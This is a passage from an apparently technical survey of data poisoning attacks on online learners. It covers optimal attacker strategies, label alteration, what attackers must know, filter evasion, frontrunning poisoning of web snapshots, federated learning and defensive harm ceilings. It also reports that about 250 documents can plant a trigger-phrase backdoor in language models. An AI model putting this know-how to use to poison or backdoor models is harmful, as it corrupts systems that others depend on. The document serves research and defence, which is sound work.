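The ten tests on real data had the same pattern, and the greedy attack did little better than making no attack in all ten. In five tests, the attacker altered features to attack online logistic regression, and in the other five it attacked soft k-means. The data included banknote measurements, sonar readings, breast-cancer records and handwritten digits. Each stream had 300 steps, and Zhang and colleagues drew the starting model and the attacker's target at random. The planner and the learned policy each received 1,000 examples in advance.

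On seven of these tests, the planner looked 80 steps ahead and matched the clairvoyant attacker. On the other three, which used logistic regression on heart-monitoring, sonar and digit data, it could look only 20 steps ahead because Zhang and colleagues limited its total running time to the 24 hours that the learned policy needed for training. In these three tests, the planner made only part of the early alteration and did worse than the learned policy. With a discount factor of 0.99, the first 20 steps account for 18% of the weight of all future costs, while the first 80 account for 55%. An attacker with a short horizon therefore ignores most of the benefit of an early alteration.

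These findings are limited because the clean examples were drawn at random, with replacement, from a finite dataset. If a dataset has 200 examples, 1,000 advance draws will miss fewer than two of them on average. The sonar and seed datasets are about that size, so the attacker had already seen almost every example that could arrive and didn't know only the order. The k-means test on handwritten ones and sevens is better evidence, because that collection has more than 10,000 images and the planner still matched an attacker who knew the future data.

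Second, the greedy results for logistic regression are hard to interpret. In the published formula, the goal cost depends only on the model before the update, which the attacker cannot change by altering the current example. A truly greedy attacker would therefore alter nothing. The k-means formula includes the updated centres, so it is a fairer test, though still a harsh one.

### How much is the guarantee worth?

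Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on how much an attacker loses by not knowing $P$. Let $\varepsilon$ be the total difference between the estimated and true distributions, $\int|\hat P(z)-P(z)|\,dz$, which is 0 if they are identical and 2 if they don't overlap at all. If the cost of each step lies between 0 and $C_{\max}$, the best policy for the estimated distribution costs at most

$$\frac{\gamma\, C_{\max}\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

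more than the best policy for the true one.

The proof first compares the cost of a single policy under the two distributions. Total future cost lies between 0 and $C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so an error of $\varepsilon$ in forecasting the next example can change the expected future cost by at most $\varepsilon C_{\max}/(2(1-\gamma))$. Adding up the discounted errors from all later steps multiplies this bound by $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$. The attacker can make this error twice, by underestimating the cost of the chosen policy and overestimating the cost of the best one, so the bound doubles.

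The bound is informative only if it is smaller than the largest possible loss, $C_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. This requires $\varepsilon < (1-\gamma)/\gamma$, or about 0.01 at the discount factor of 0.99 that Zhang and colleagues used. Their finite-sample theorem makes it possible to work out how much data this takes. For a stream with $N$ possible data points and $n$ independent samples, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

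$$\varepsilon \le 2\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2^{N+1}}{\delta}}.$$

With 100 possible data points and 95% confidence, the theorem requires roughly 1.4 million samples to guarantee that $\varepsilon$ is below 0.01. With the 1,000 samples used in the experiments, it guarantees only that $\varepsilon$ is below about 0.38. The resulting upper bound on the attacker's loss is about 38 times the largest possible loss.

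The theorem still shows that the loss disappears as the estimate improves, but the evidence that attackers can do nearly as well as if they knew the future comes from the experiments. The bound is probably so loose because it allows for cost functions that depend on the exact probability of every data point. A learner with a learning rate of 0.01 responds to something like an average over a hundred or more examples, and an attacker can estimate that average from far less data than the exact probabilities would require.

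### Altering labels

Margiotta, Goldt and Sanguinetti (2023), in *Attacks on Online Learners*, studied a simpler attack and obtained exact formulas for its effect. Their attacker leaves the inputs alone and alters only the labels. A "teacher" model supplies the clean label $y^{\mathrm t}$ for each input, the attacker has a target model that would give the label $y^*$, and the learner, or "student", receives the mixture

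$$y^\dagger = (1-a)\,y^{\mathrm t} + a\,y^*.$$

The labels are numbers, so the attacker can change them by any amount. At each step the attacker chooses one value of $a$ for the whole batch, where $a=0$ leaves the labels clean, $a=1$ changes them to the attacker's target labels, and $a>1$ overshoots those targets. The penalty for an alteration is proportional to $Ca^2$, so a small $C$ means a small penalty and a strong attack. The student learns from clean data until it settles, and then the attack begins.

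Margiotta and colleagues measure success by the relative distance $d$ between the student's and the teacher's predictions, which is 0 when the student agrees with the teacher and 1 when, on the path between them, it has reached the attacker's target. Suppose the student is linear, the batches are very large and $a$ stays constant. The student then learns the mixture, so in the long run $d=a$. The attacker's cost at each step is proportional to

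$$(1-a)^2 + Ca^2,$$

where the first term is for missing the target and the second is for altering the labels. The total is lowest at

$$a = d = \frac{1}{C+1}.$$

Assuming that long-run costs dominate, Margiotta and colleagues reached the same result from the full control problem, where $a$ may vary over time.

In classification, this smooth formula leads to a sudden collapse. If the attacker wants the opposite of every correct answer, the target's weights are $-w^{\mathrm t}$ and the student's weights settle at

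$$(1-2d)\,w^{\mathrm t} = \frac{C-1}{C+1}\,w^{\mathrm t}.$$

When $C$ is above 1, the student's predictions are weaker than the teacher's but keep the same sign, so every classification is still correct. When $C$ is below 1, every sign flips and every classification is wrong. (The published formula for accuracy reverses this step, but the derivation and the experiments both support the direction given here.) Lowering $C$ from 1.1 to 0.9 therefore reduces accuracy from 100% to zero, although it raises the attacker's alteration only from 0.48 to 0.53.

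In this model, an operator who monitors only accuracy would get no warning before the collapse, but one who also monitors the strength of the predictions would see them shrink towards zero. The sudden drop in accuracy also depends on the attacker's target being the exact opposite of the truth. If the target disagreed with the teacher on only some inputs, the boundary between the classes would turn gradually and accuracy would fall more smoothly.

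### Batch size and partial control

Small batches let the attacker adjust the size of the alteration to the input. For the same value of $a$, altering a label moves the student further on inputs where the teacher and the target disagree strongly. With one example per batch, the attacker can make large alterations on these inputs and small ones elsewhere. In a large batch, a single value of $a$ applies to all the examples, so these differences average out.

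For inputs drawn from a standard bell curve, Margiotta and colleagues found that a greedy attack on batches of size $P$ moves the average student to

$$d = \frac{1}{\frac{P}{P+2}\,C+1}.$$

The factor $P/(P+2)$ is easiest to derive for an input with a single feature $x$. The greedy alteration is proportional to the batch average of $x^2$, and the effect of an alteration of a given size on the student is proportional to the same average. The overall effect is therefore proportional to the square of the average, and the expected value of that square is $1+2/P$. This effectively divides $C$ by $1+2/P$, which is the same as multiplying it by $P/(P+2)$. Other input distributions would give a different factor, since it depends on how often extreme inputs occur.

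| Batch size | Distance $d$ at $C=1$ | Average alteration $a$ at $C=1$ | Price at which $d=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| Very large | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |

When the student trains on one example at a time, the attacker moves it further while altering labels half as much on average. The student's weights also fluctuate more when batches are small, so accuracy falls gradually around the threshold instead of suddenly.

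Collecting data into larger batches protects a learner only against an attacker who has to alter every label in a batch the same way. When Margiotta and colleagues let the attacker choose a separate alteration for each label, the distance was $1/(C/3+1)$ for batches of any size, including one. Attackers who submit their own labels can usually vary them, so larger batches would give little protection against them.

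Limiting the attacker's share of the data helps more. If the attacker controls a fraction $\rho$ of each batch, applies the same alteration to all of it and doesn't allow for the clean examples in the rest, then

$$d = \frac{1}{\frac{P}{\rho P+2}\,C+1}.$$

For large batches this distance is roughly $1/(C/\rho+1)$, so controlling a tenth of the data instead of all of it has the same effect as multiplying $C$ by ten. With batches of 100 and $C=1$, an attacker who controls half of each batch moves the student to a distance of about 0.34, and one who controls a tenth moves it to about 0.11. Simulations agreed with this formula, and a logistic regression on handwritten digits followed it approximately.

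The formula also assumes that the attacker can move labels past its target. In a large batch, the student's distance $d$ is $\rho$ times the alteration $a$. Without this ability, $a$ is at most 1, so $d$ is at most $\rho$. In this model, an attacker with less than half of the data could then never reverse the classifier, however small the penalty for altering labels.

### Tests on images

Margiotta and colleagues tested greedy attacks on two image tasks, telling ones from sevens in MNIST and cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. For the digits, they attacked LeNet, a small neural network that updated all its weights, and logistic regression on ten summary features. For cats and dogs, they used VGG11 and ResNet18, two larger networks already trained on ImageNet, and updated only the last layer.

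All four learners behaved much as the linear theory predicts. They ended up further from the teacher as the attacker's penalty for altering data decreased, and their accuracy collapsed once the penalty fell below a threshold. The attack was also more effective with smaller batches. VGG11 and ResNet18 also had weight decay, a regulariser that kept them some distance from both the clean teacher and the attacker's target.

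These results only weakly support extending the theory to neural networks. The last layer of VGG11 and ResNet18 had ten inputs and one output, so the part that kept learning was hardly larger than the logistic regression. LeNet is a stronger test, but each of its results comes from a single run because tuning the attack took so long. The clean labels also came from a trained teacher with the same architecture as the student, so they lacked errors that human labels would contain.

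### Why greedy attacks fail in one study and succeed in the other

Zhang and colleagues' greedy attacker achieved almost nothing, but Margiotta and colleagues found that greedy attacks nearly matched clairvoyant ones and did better than a reinforcement-learning policy. They used artificial data to test four kinds of attack on a linear model, a perceptron (a linear model with a squashed output) and a small neural network. An attack with constant $a$ had the highest running cost. For the neural network, there was no clairvoyant result because the optimisation was too hard, and the learned policy was given only the last layer's weights.

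The two studies use the word "greedy" for different rules. Zhang and colleagues' attacker minimises the cost of the current step. Margiotta and colleagues' attacker minimises

$$\text{cost of the alteration now} + \tilde\gamma \times \text{distance from the target after the next update},$$

where the weight $\tilde\gamma$ can be much larger than 1. For the linear student with standardised inputs they set it to $D/\eta$, the number of features divided by the learning rate. This is roughly the number of steps that the student takes to forget an alteration. In most of their runs it was 50.

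A running estimate of the kind used earlier makes the effect of this weight visible. Suppose clean values average 0, the learning rate is 0.01 and the attacker wants the estimate $m$ to be 1. Adding $s$ to the newest value costs $s^2$, and the attacker pays $10(1-m)^2$ for the distance that remains after the update. The learning rate and the factor of 10 are the same as in Zhang and colleagues' clustering experiment. If the attacker multiplies the second cost by a weight $w$, the best choice is

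$$s = 0.1\,w\,(1-m).$$

In the long run, the estimate settles at the average of the poisoned values, so $m=s$. With $w=1$, it settles at only 0.09. The alteration moves the next estimate by just a hundredth of its own size, so a large one never seems worth its price. With $w=100$, which is 1 divided by the learning rate, the estimate settles at 0.91. This is also the value that minimises the long-run cost $10(1-m)^2+m^2$. (With future costs discounted at 0.99, the right weight is about 50 and the estimate settles at 0.83.)

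Zhang and colleagues' greedy attack therefore fails because the attacker ignores how long the next step's effect will last and so undervalues that step, not because the attacker looks only one step ahead. If the effect fades at a steady, known rate, a single weight on the next step can replace a long plan. With the right weight, the attacker even puts in the same early effort as the planner, since $s$ is largest when the estimate is far from the target.

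Margiotta and colleagues found that greedy alterations were usually larger than clairvoyant ones on the same data, except where the clairvoyant attacker made a very large one. An attacker who knows the stream can save large alterations for the examples where they will have the most effect. The comparison concerns the long run, after the student has settled under attack, so an attacker with a deadline might need a different weight.

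The attacker also has to know what weight to use. For a linear model with simple inputs, the attacker can calculate it from the learning rate and the number of features. For anything more complicated, Margiotta and colleagues' attacker simulates the learner on past data with different weights and keeps the one with the lowest total cost. This requires a good copy of the learner and a sample of its data. A neural network forgets at different speeds in different directions, so a single weight can only be a compromise. A greedy attacker doesn't need to see future data or plan a long sequence of moves, but one who misjudges the learning rate could end up with the weak version of the attack.

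### Attacks and guarantees since 2025

The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) still listed attacks on incrementally updated models as a subject for future research. Some newer work keeps the one-step approach but limits what the attacker can do. In *Approaching the Harm of Gradient Attacks While Only Flipping Labels*, El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi (2025) studied an attacker who sees the model's parameters and can replace a label with another valid one, but cannot blend labels. The attacker may flip only a limited share of labels in each round.

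Finding the best label flips over a whole training run would require searching a vast number of combinations whose effects depend on all later updates. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi instead choose the flips that turn the current gradient furthest away from a reference direction. For general damage, this direction is the honest gradient. An attacker who wants to reach a target model $\theta^\dagger$ uses $\theta^\dagger-\theta_t$, because the learner moves against the gradient it receives. For logistic regression, the attacker can score each available example by how much its most harmful label would help the attack, then flip the highest-scoring ones. El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi proved that this choice is optimal by this measure in a single round, but left open how to find the best attack over a whole run.

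This attacker doesn't need Margiotta and colleagues' weight. Any flip that helps is worth making, because flips carry no penalty and the attacker can't save unused ones for later rounds. In tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the chosen flips generally lowered accuracy more than the same number of random flips.

For the same number of flipped labels, the attack was often more harmful when the attacker had access to more of the data. An attacker who can reach half of the examples and flip a tenth of their labels changes 5% of all labels. An attacker who can reach only 5% of the examples and flips all their labels changes the same number, but has far fewer labels to choose from. Margiotta and colleagues' results on single examples have a similar explanation, since their attacker also gains by targeting the inputs where a changed label has the most effect.

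Researchers have also applied the control formulation to other settings. The attacker in *Learning to Attack* (2026) alters the information given to a bandit learner and plans using a surrogate of the learner's policy. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Hu and Duan, 2026) analyses a game in which the attacker and defender both see only the current dataset.

Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, used the same kind of decision process to protect the learner. They assume that each arriving example is poisoned with a fixed probability and that the attacker chooses it from an allowed set $\mathcal A$ after observing everything so far. They then calculate a ceiling on the long-run average harm. Let $\ell(\theta)$ be the harm done by model $\theta$, and let $V$ be any suitable function that assigns a number to each model. The average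 harm cannot exceed

$$\sup_{\theta,\;a\in\mathcal A}\Big(\ell(\theta)+\mathbb{E}[V(\theta')]-V(\theta)\Big),$$

where $\theta'$ is the model after the next update. Along a run, each $V(\theta')$ cancels against the $V(\theta)$ of the following step. Only the first and last values remain, and their effect on a long average disappears. Every choice of $V$ therefore gives a valid ceiling, and the defender can search for the one that gives the lowest.

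This ceiling holds even for an attacker who knows the data distribution exactly, though not for a clairvoyant one. Zhang and colleagues' bound, by contrast, depends on how well the attacker estimates the distribution. The defender still needs to know something about the clean data. Bose and colleagues dealt with this by choosing the learning rate and regulariser on related tasks, such as telling fours from nines, then testing them on ones and sevens.

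Bose and colleagues calculated ceilings on the harm from poisoning for estimating an average, for linear classifiers on three image collections, and for a linear model that predicts how people rate a chatbot's answers. In the image tests, they poisoned between 1% and 5% of examples, and the harm from three simple attacks always stayed below the ceiling. None of those attacks planned several updates ahead or weighted the next step by the learner's timescale. The gap between the measured harm and the ceiling may therefore mean that the ceiling is too high or that the attacks were too weak. The researchers left deep networks for future work.

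## What the attacker must know about the training pipeline

The attackers in the last section couldn't see future data, but most of them knew almost everything else about the learner, including its update rule and current parameters. Real attackers are more likely to know only some of these things. Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report*, describe a commercial malware detector with a public architecture and private training data from customers' machines. Some of its features (the program properties it measures) are public and others are secret. The terms "white-box" and "black-box" are too coarse for such a case. A more useful analysis asks what the attacker uses each piece of information for, how the attacker might get it, and how much a wrong guess would weaken the attack.

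### Data and order

An attacker who has past data can rerun the learner's updates on it to reproduce the current model, and can use it to estimate what data will arrive next. Anyone can collect public data such as product reviews, and a dishonest employee may be able to read a company's database. For private data such as email, attackers have to gather similar examples elsewhere, so their copy of the model will be somewhat wrong.

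Future training data and its order determine how much each poisoned example continues to affect the model. Zhang and colleagues' planner did almost as well without this knowledge, but their data came from a distribution that never changed. If spammers change tactics next month, this month's mail is a poor guide to the data a spam filter will train on then.

Sometimes the attacker needs to know only one class that the model will learn later. *Catastrophic Learning* (Kluss and Bunzel, 2026) studies continual learning, in which a model learns a sequence of tasks while trying to keep what it learned earlier. In the paper's label-exchange attack, the attacker gives current examples the label of a later class. For example, the attacker might label pictures of twos as nines to make it harder for a digit recogniser to learn real nines. The attacker doesn't need to know the model or the method it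 uses to avoid forgetting.

### The model and its updates

An attacker who knows the model's current parameters can work out which examples will change it most. In the spam filter from the first section, these were the emails whose labels contradicted the filter's score. An attacker with out-of-date parameters may send emails that hardly change the filter.

An attacker who sees all the training data and knows the update rule may not need to steal the parameters. Two running estimates that receive the same values move closer together at every step, because each update reduces the influence of their starting points. At a learning rate of 0.01, less than 1% of the initial difference remains after 500 steps. Two copies of a classifier also tend to converge, though more slowly in directions where the loss has little curvature, and in a neural network the difference may even grow. Stolen parameters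 go out of date unless the attacker also sees the data that arrives after the theft.

The model family, such as linear classifiers or neural networks, determines what kind of copy of the model the attacker has to build. Attackers can guess the family from a company's publications or the software it uses. They can also send the system many inputs and train a copy on its outputs.

The learning rate determines where in the data stream poison works best, so an attacker who guesses the rate wrong may put the poison in the wrong place. Suppose an attacker controls 40 of the 400 values that feed the running estimate and cares only about the final estimate. The table gives the combined weight of those 40 values for two of the learning rates discussed earlier.

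| Position of the poison | Constant rate of 0.005 | Rate of $0.25/t$ |
|---|---|---|
| First 40 values | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Last 40 values | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| Every tenth value | 0.09 | 0.07 |

An attacker who confuses the two schedules loses more than four-fifths of the possible effect. Spreading the poison evenly is safer for an attacker who doesn't know the schedule, though it achieves much less than a correct guess. Batch size also matters, because if the learner averages gradients in batches of 32, a single poisoned example has only 1/32 of the influence it would have in an update of its own.

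### Labels and filters

An attacker who doesn't control the labels has to predict them. A wrong prediction can do more damage than wasting an example, because the opposite label pushes the model the other way. Suciu and colleagues tested this on Android apps with VirusTotal, a service that scans files with many antivirus products. They created 19,632 apps meant to be labelled benign. VirusTotal labelled 7,785 of them malicious, probably because antivirus products had started to detect the original apps after the researchers' dataset was labelled. Of the other 11,847 apps, 89% were labelled benign. Overall, only 54% of the apps got the label the attacker needed, mainly because the attacker's information was old. An attacker could avoid much of this loss by checking the original apps first.

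Knowledge of the filter allows the attacker to choose the strongest example that will still get through. Someone who guesses too high has the example rejected, while someone who guesses too low wastes some of its possible effect. Suppose an example of strength $s$ has an effect of $s$ if it passes the filter and no effect otherwise. The filter's threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. An attacker who knows the threshold achieves an average effect of 1. One who doesn't know it achieves an average of

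$$s\left(1-\frac{s}{2}\right),$$

which is at most 0.5, at $s=1$. If the attacker can narrow the threshold down to between 0.8 and 1.2, however, an example of strength 0.8 always passes. Rough knowledge of the filter is then worth 80% as much as exact knowledge. Attackers can get it by submitting test examples, if they can tell which ones the system accepts.

### When the system collects its data

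Many systems collect data first and train on it later, for instance by taking a snapshot of a website. An attacker whose edits will soon be undone needs one to be in place when the system takes the snapshot. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023) calls this frontrunning poisoning. Wikipedia is an obvious target, because anyone can edit most articles but volunteers quickly revert much of the vandalism. If the snapshot program works through the articles in a predictable order, the attacker can estimate when it will reach a particular one.

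A simple model shows how much this knowledge is worth. Suppose moderators revert a malicious edit after $m$ minutes on average, with the same chance of reversion in every minute. The attacker knows only that the snapshot will happen at some time in the next $W$ minutes, and makes one edit at the start of that period. The chance that the snapshot includes the edit is

$$\frac{m}{W}\left(1-e^{-W/m}\right).$$

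If $m$ is 10 minutes, the chance is 95% when the attacker knows the snapshot time to within a minute, 17% when they know it to within an hour, and 0.02% when they know only that it falls in the next 30 days. An attacker could repeat the edit, but moderators would probably notice and block the account.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* recommends two remedies: taking snapshots of the content in random order, which makes $W$ larger, and holding new content back for a while to apply any reversions that trusted moderators make in the meantime. In the simple model, a one-hour delay would leave only 0.25% of malicious edits in place. Neither remedy stops an edit that moderators leave alone because it looks harmless.

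A learner that trains on each edit as it arrives is easier to poison in this respect, since the attacker doesn't need to predict when a snapshot will be taken. Reverting the edit later doesn't undo the model's update. The learner could hold new data back before training on it, but it would then adapt more slowly to legitimate changes.

### Whether the attacker can see the effect

Feedback can replace several other kinds of knowledge. Suppose a spam filter displays its scores, and the attacker sees the score of a three-word email fall from 2 to 1.736 after the filter learns from a spam label on it. Under the update rule from the first section, and ignoring the regulariser, each of the three weights fell by $\eta/(1+e^{-2})$. The learning rate is therefore

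$$\eta = \frac{0.264\,(1+e^{-2})}{3} \approx 0.1.$$

In practice, other emails would arrive between the two measurements, so the attacker would need to repeat the test and average the results. If the filter reveals only whether an email went to the inbox or the spam folder, the attacker gets much less information from each test. If the system retrains once a week, the attacker has only about fifty chances a year to learn from mistakes.

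### What published online attacks assume

The main papers on online attacks differ most in what they assume the attacker knows about later data. In most of them, the attacker knows the current model or can calculate it.

| Attack | Later data | Current parameters | Update rule and settings | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Chaudhuri | All of it, in order | Can calculate them | Known | Attacker may change them |
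| Wang and colleagues, semi-online | All the clean data | Can calculate them | Known | Attacker's or someone else's, depending on the defence |
| Zhang and colleagues, planner | Unknown | Known | Known | Unchanged in the classification tests |
| Zhang and colleagues, learned policy | Unknown | Known | Formula not needed, but a simulator is | Unchanged in the classification tests |
| Margiotta and colleagues, greedy attack | Unknown | Known | Known | Attacker changes them |
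| El-Kabid and El-Mhamdi | Unknown | Known | Known | Attacker flips some of them |
| Shumailov and colleagues, black-box | Seen in the first pass | Replaced by a surrogate | Unknown | Unchanged |
| Kluss and Bunzel, label exchange | One later label | Not needed | Not needed | Attacker changes them |
| Kluss and Bunzel, gradient attacks | The next task's data, in two of the four attacks | Known | Known | Unchanged |

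In the papers by Wang and Chaudhuri and by Wang and colleagues, the learner has a filter and the attacker knows exactly which examples the filter accepts. These attackers rarely have trouble with timing, because the learner updates after every example or batch and they know when it updates.

Zhang and colleagues call their learned policy "model-free" because it doesn't need the formula for the update rule. But the policy learns by trial and error, so it needs a system to practise on. In the experiments, they trained it on a simulation of the attack that used the learner's real update rule and starting model. An attacker without such a simulator would have to practise on the live system and couldn't reset it after each attempt. Early mistakes would also use up part of the budget and might alert the operator.

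A simulator is easier to get if the attacker can buy the product or download the software, even without understanding how it works inside. The attacker then still lacks the data and settings of the particular installation.

### Surrogate models and transfer

An attacker who cannot copy the target exactly can train a surrogate model on similar data and design poison against it, hoping that the poison also works on the target. Researchers call this transfer. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis et al., 2018) analyses when it succeeds. The paper's black-box attacker knows which features the target uses but not its training data or type of classifier, and cannot query it.

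Suppose the attacker changes a training example by a small amount of length $\epsilon$, in the direction that most increases the surrogate's loss on clean validation data. Let $\hat g$ be the gradient of this loss with respect to the example for the surrogate, and $g$ the corresponding gradient for the target. To a first approximation, the target's loss increases by

$$\epsilon\,\frac{\hat g^\top g}{\|\hat g\|} = \epsilon\,\|g\|\cos\alpha,$$

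where $\alpha$ is the angle between the two gradients. A fully informed attacker has $\hat g=g$ and achieves the maximum, $\epsilon\|g\|$. At an angle of 60 degrees, the attack has half that effect. At 90 degrees it has none, and at larger angles the change helps the learner.

The formula contains two of the three factors that Demontis and colleagues identify, the size of the target's gradient and the alignment between the gradients. Strong regularisation tends to make the target's gradient smaller. The third factor is how much the surrogate's loss varies when the attacker trains it on a different sample of data. If it varies a lot, the attacker may find a weakness that exists only in the surrogate. Simpler surrogates vary less, so they are usually better, even against complicated targets. Demontis and colleagues report that experiments on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces confirmed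 their analysis for both evasion and poisoning.

These experiments used offline learners, but the formula also applies to a small change in an online stream if $g$ is the gradient from the backward calculation described earlier. The surrogate must then approximate the learner's updates as well as its predictions. If the surrogate's learning rate were wrong, the relative sizes of the gradients at different positions would be wrong too, so the attacker might know how to alter each example but choose the wrong ones to alter.

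### Measuring the cost of ignorance

Suciu and colleagues' FAIL framework describes attackers by what they know about the features, the learning algorithm, and the training instances, and by which features they can change, which it calls leverage. The researchers then weakened their own poisoning attack, StingRay, in one of these respects at a time.

Suciu and colleagues mainly attacked a copy of Drebin, an Android malware detector that uses a linear classifier with 545,333 features. To make the detector classify one malicious app as benign, the attacker adds some of that app's features to as many as 425 benign apps in the training data. The attacker tests the poisoned apps on a surrogate model before releasing them. Suciu and colleagues simulated 1,717 such attacks in each condition and trained the detector from scratch on the poisoned data.

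| What the attacker lacked | Success on the surrogate | Success on the real detector |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| 80% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| 40% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| The learning algorithm | 42% | 33% |
| The classifier's settings | 38% | 35% |
| 90% of the training data | 69% | 27% |
| All the training data, replaced by a small similar sample | 53% | 21% |

Not knowing some of the features weakened the attack by far the most. It also made the attacker overconfident, since an attacker who knew only a fifth of the features would expect 79% of attacks to succeed. An attacker who couldn't see the effect on the real detector would have no reason to change the plan.

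Limited knowledge reduced the attack's success much less on an image classifier. The attack succeeded on 70% of targets with full knowledge and on 65–67% when the attacker used a network with the wrong number of layers or neurons. When the attacker couldn't see the outer parts of the images, it succeeded on 63–71%. Suciu and colleagues used only 100 targets, so differences of about five percentage points could easily be due to chance.

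Even the fully informed attacker expected 78% success on the images but achieved 70%. Suciu and colleagues traced the gap to the machine-learning software, which didn't always process the examples in the same order. Small random differences in order can make an attack less reliable even if the attacker knows the data, model and settings exactly.

How much of the data the attacker could change also had a large effect, separate from what the attacker knew. An attack on a system that predicts data breaches had a success rate of 63% in one scenario and 5% in another where the attacker could change fewer features. A system that combines data from unrelated sources is harder to poison, even for an attacker who knows everything about it.

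Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020), in *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, asked whether published attacks on image classifiers depended on the conditions of the original experiments. One of these attacks, feature collision, shows why they might. The attacker starts with a harmless training image $x_b$ and looks for a similar image $x$ whose internal representation $f(x)$ in the network is close to that of the target image $x_t$:

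$$\min_x\; \|f(x)-f(x_t)\|^2 + \beta\,\|x-x_b\|^2.$$

After training on $x$ with its ordinary label, the network is likely to give $x_t$ the same label. But the two images are close together only in the network the attacker used. A different network may represent them quite differently.

Schwarzschild and colleagues first repeated four attacks under roughly their original conditions, with 100 trials each, and found success rates between 69% and 92%. They then changed one condition at a time. Data augmentation, the common practice of randomly flipping and cropping training images, reduced the success rate of feature collision from 92% to 51% and that of convex polytope, a related attack, from 88% to 19%. When the victim used a different architecture from the attacker's, three of the four attacks succeeded less than 20% of the time. Flipping the target image horizontally reduced the success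 rate of feature collision to 7%, so the attacker also has to know exactly which picture the system will see.

In one standard test, a network with fixed internal layers learned a new final layer from 2,500 images, 25 of which the attacker could change slightly. The strongest attack, Bullseye Polytope, succeeded 85% of the time when the attacker had the victim's exact network and 8.5% when the victim used a different one. When the victim instead trained the whole network from scratch on a dataset with 500 poisoned images, Bullseye Polytope succeeded only about 2% of the time, while a newer attack called Witches' Brew succeeded 26% of the time. An online system that updates only its last layer may therefore be much easier to attack than one that updates the whole network, provided the attacker can get a copy of the fixed layers.

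Both studies are several years old, and because they used offline learners, they don't measure the effect of misjudging a learning rate or a retraining schedule. The closest online evidence is from the experiments described earlier, in which Zhang and colleagues measured how much knowing future data helps an attacker, and Wang and Chaudhuri measured how much the order of the data matters.

### Attacks that need little knowledge

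Newer work shows that some attackers don't need much of this information. Souly and colleagues trained language models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch, adding documents that taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. Attackers had usually thought of the amount of poisoned data they needed as a percentage of the training data, which would require far more documents for a larger model. If the necessary number stays roughly constant, an attacker doesn't need to know how large the model or its dataset is.

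Schwarzschild and colleagues had already concluded that the percentage of data poisoned doesn't describe an attacker's budget by itself. When they poisoned 1% of image datasets of different sizes, attack success changed with the size of the dataset, but in no consistent direction.

Souly and colleagues' result makes the size of the dataset less important to the attacker, but it may not extend to behaviours more complicated than producing gibberish, or to much larger models. The attacker still has to get the documents through collection and filtering. In the fine-tuning experiments described earlier, the position of the poison in training and the learning rate also made a large difference.

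Kluss and Bunzel's attacks also differ in what the attacker must know. Unlike the label-exchange attack, their four gradient attacks make smaller, calculated changes to the images, and the attacker needs the model and the learning strategy to calculate them. Kluss and Bunzel suggest that an attacker who doesn't have the model could copy it by querying it.

Together with the older experiments, this suggests that a lack of knowledge hinders attackers most when the poison has to look harmless. An attacker who can insert examples with obviously wrong labels or strange text can teach the model a new association directly, but one who can make only tiny changes to correctly labelled images has to exploit details of a particular network. Filters and human reviewers therefore remove crude poison and also force attackers to use subtler methods, which require more knowledge.

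### Federated learning

In federated learning, many devices train a shared model without sending their data to a central server. In each round, the server sends the current model to the participants, who train it on their own data and send back their changes. A malicious participant therefore receives the current parameters and the training code. The main unknowns are the other participants' data and changes, and sometimes the rule the server uses to combine the changes.

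If the server simply averages the changes $u_i$ from $n$ participants, the new model is $w+\frac1n\sum_i u_i$. A participant who wants it to equal a target model $\theta^\dagger$ can send

$$u = n(\theta^\dagger-w)-\sum_{\text{others}} u_i.$$

The attacker doesn't know the other participants' changes but can estimate them by training honestly on clean data. The new model then differs from the target by $1/n$ times the sum of the errors in these estimates. If the model has almost finished learning, the honest changes are small and the attacker can ignore them with little effect on the result. Full knowledge of the other participants therefore helps the attacker little against simple averaging.

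Knowledge of the training pipeline helps the attacker more if the server rejects changes that are very different from the others. The attacker then has to estimate how much the honest changes vary, and faces the same choice as with any filter of unknown strictness. A participant who can alter only its data, and not the training code, is also much weaker, because it can send only changes that some set of training examples would produce.

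### How much should a defender assume the attacker knows?

Demontis and colleagues give the usual worst-case argument for assuming a fully informed attacker, and describe white-box results as upper bounds on the damage. Suciu and colleagues object that a test which exaggerates the attacker's abilities misrepresents the threat. Depending on the test, the Bullseye Polytope attack is either a serious danger or a minor one, and that difference affects how organisations spend their money. Schwarzschild and colleagues cite a survey of 28 organisations that feared data poisoning more than any other attack on machine learning.

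A white-box test doesn't guarantee an upper bound on the attacker's success, because it measures only one attack and a better one may exist. On the image classifier, StingRay succeeded 78% of the time when the attacker could change only part of each image, compared with 70% without that restriction. The difference could be chance, but an optimal attack should never do worse with fewer restrictions.

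The disagreement matters most when secrecy is the defence. Suciu and colleagues suggest keeping some features secret, and their malware results support the idea, but their attackers did not try to discover the missing features. A real attacker could spend months probing an online system, changing one property of an app at a time and watching how the detector responds. Secret features would slow this attacker down, but the defender would also need to replace them from time to time and limit what outsiders can learn from the system's outputs.

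The first section's rule against relying on secrecy covers the update rule, the settings and the general design of the filter. It doesn't cover future data, since it is more realistic to assume that the attacker can forecast the data well than that they know it perfectly. The current parameters fall in between, because an attacker can steal them but the copy soon goes out of date. Anyone estimating the danger from outsiders should also test weaker attackers, including ones with crude methods, since an attacker who needs only a few hundred suitable documents may not need the rest of this information.

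## Attacks that work against an unknown learning algorithm

Some attackers need to know only that the learning algorithm works well, not which algorithm it is. This applies to online learners that repeatedly choose among several options and get feedback only on the option they chose. If an attacker can alter that feedback, then the faster the learner finds the best option, the less the attacker has to alter to make it settle on a bad one.

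### Bandits and regret

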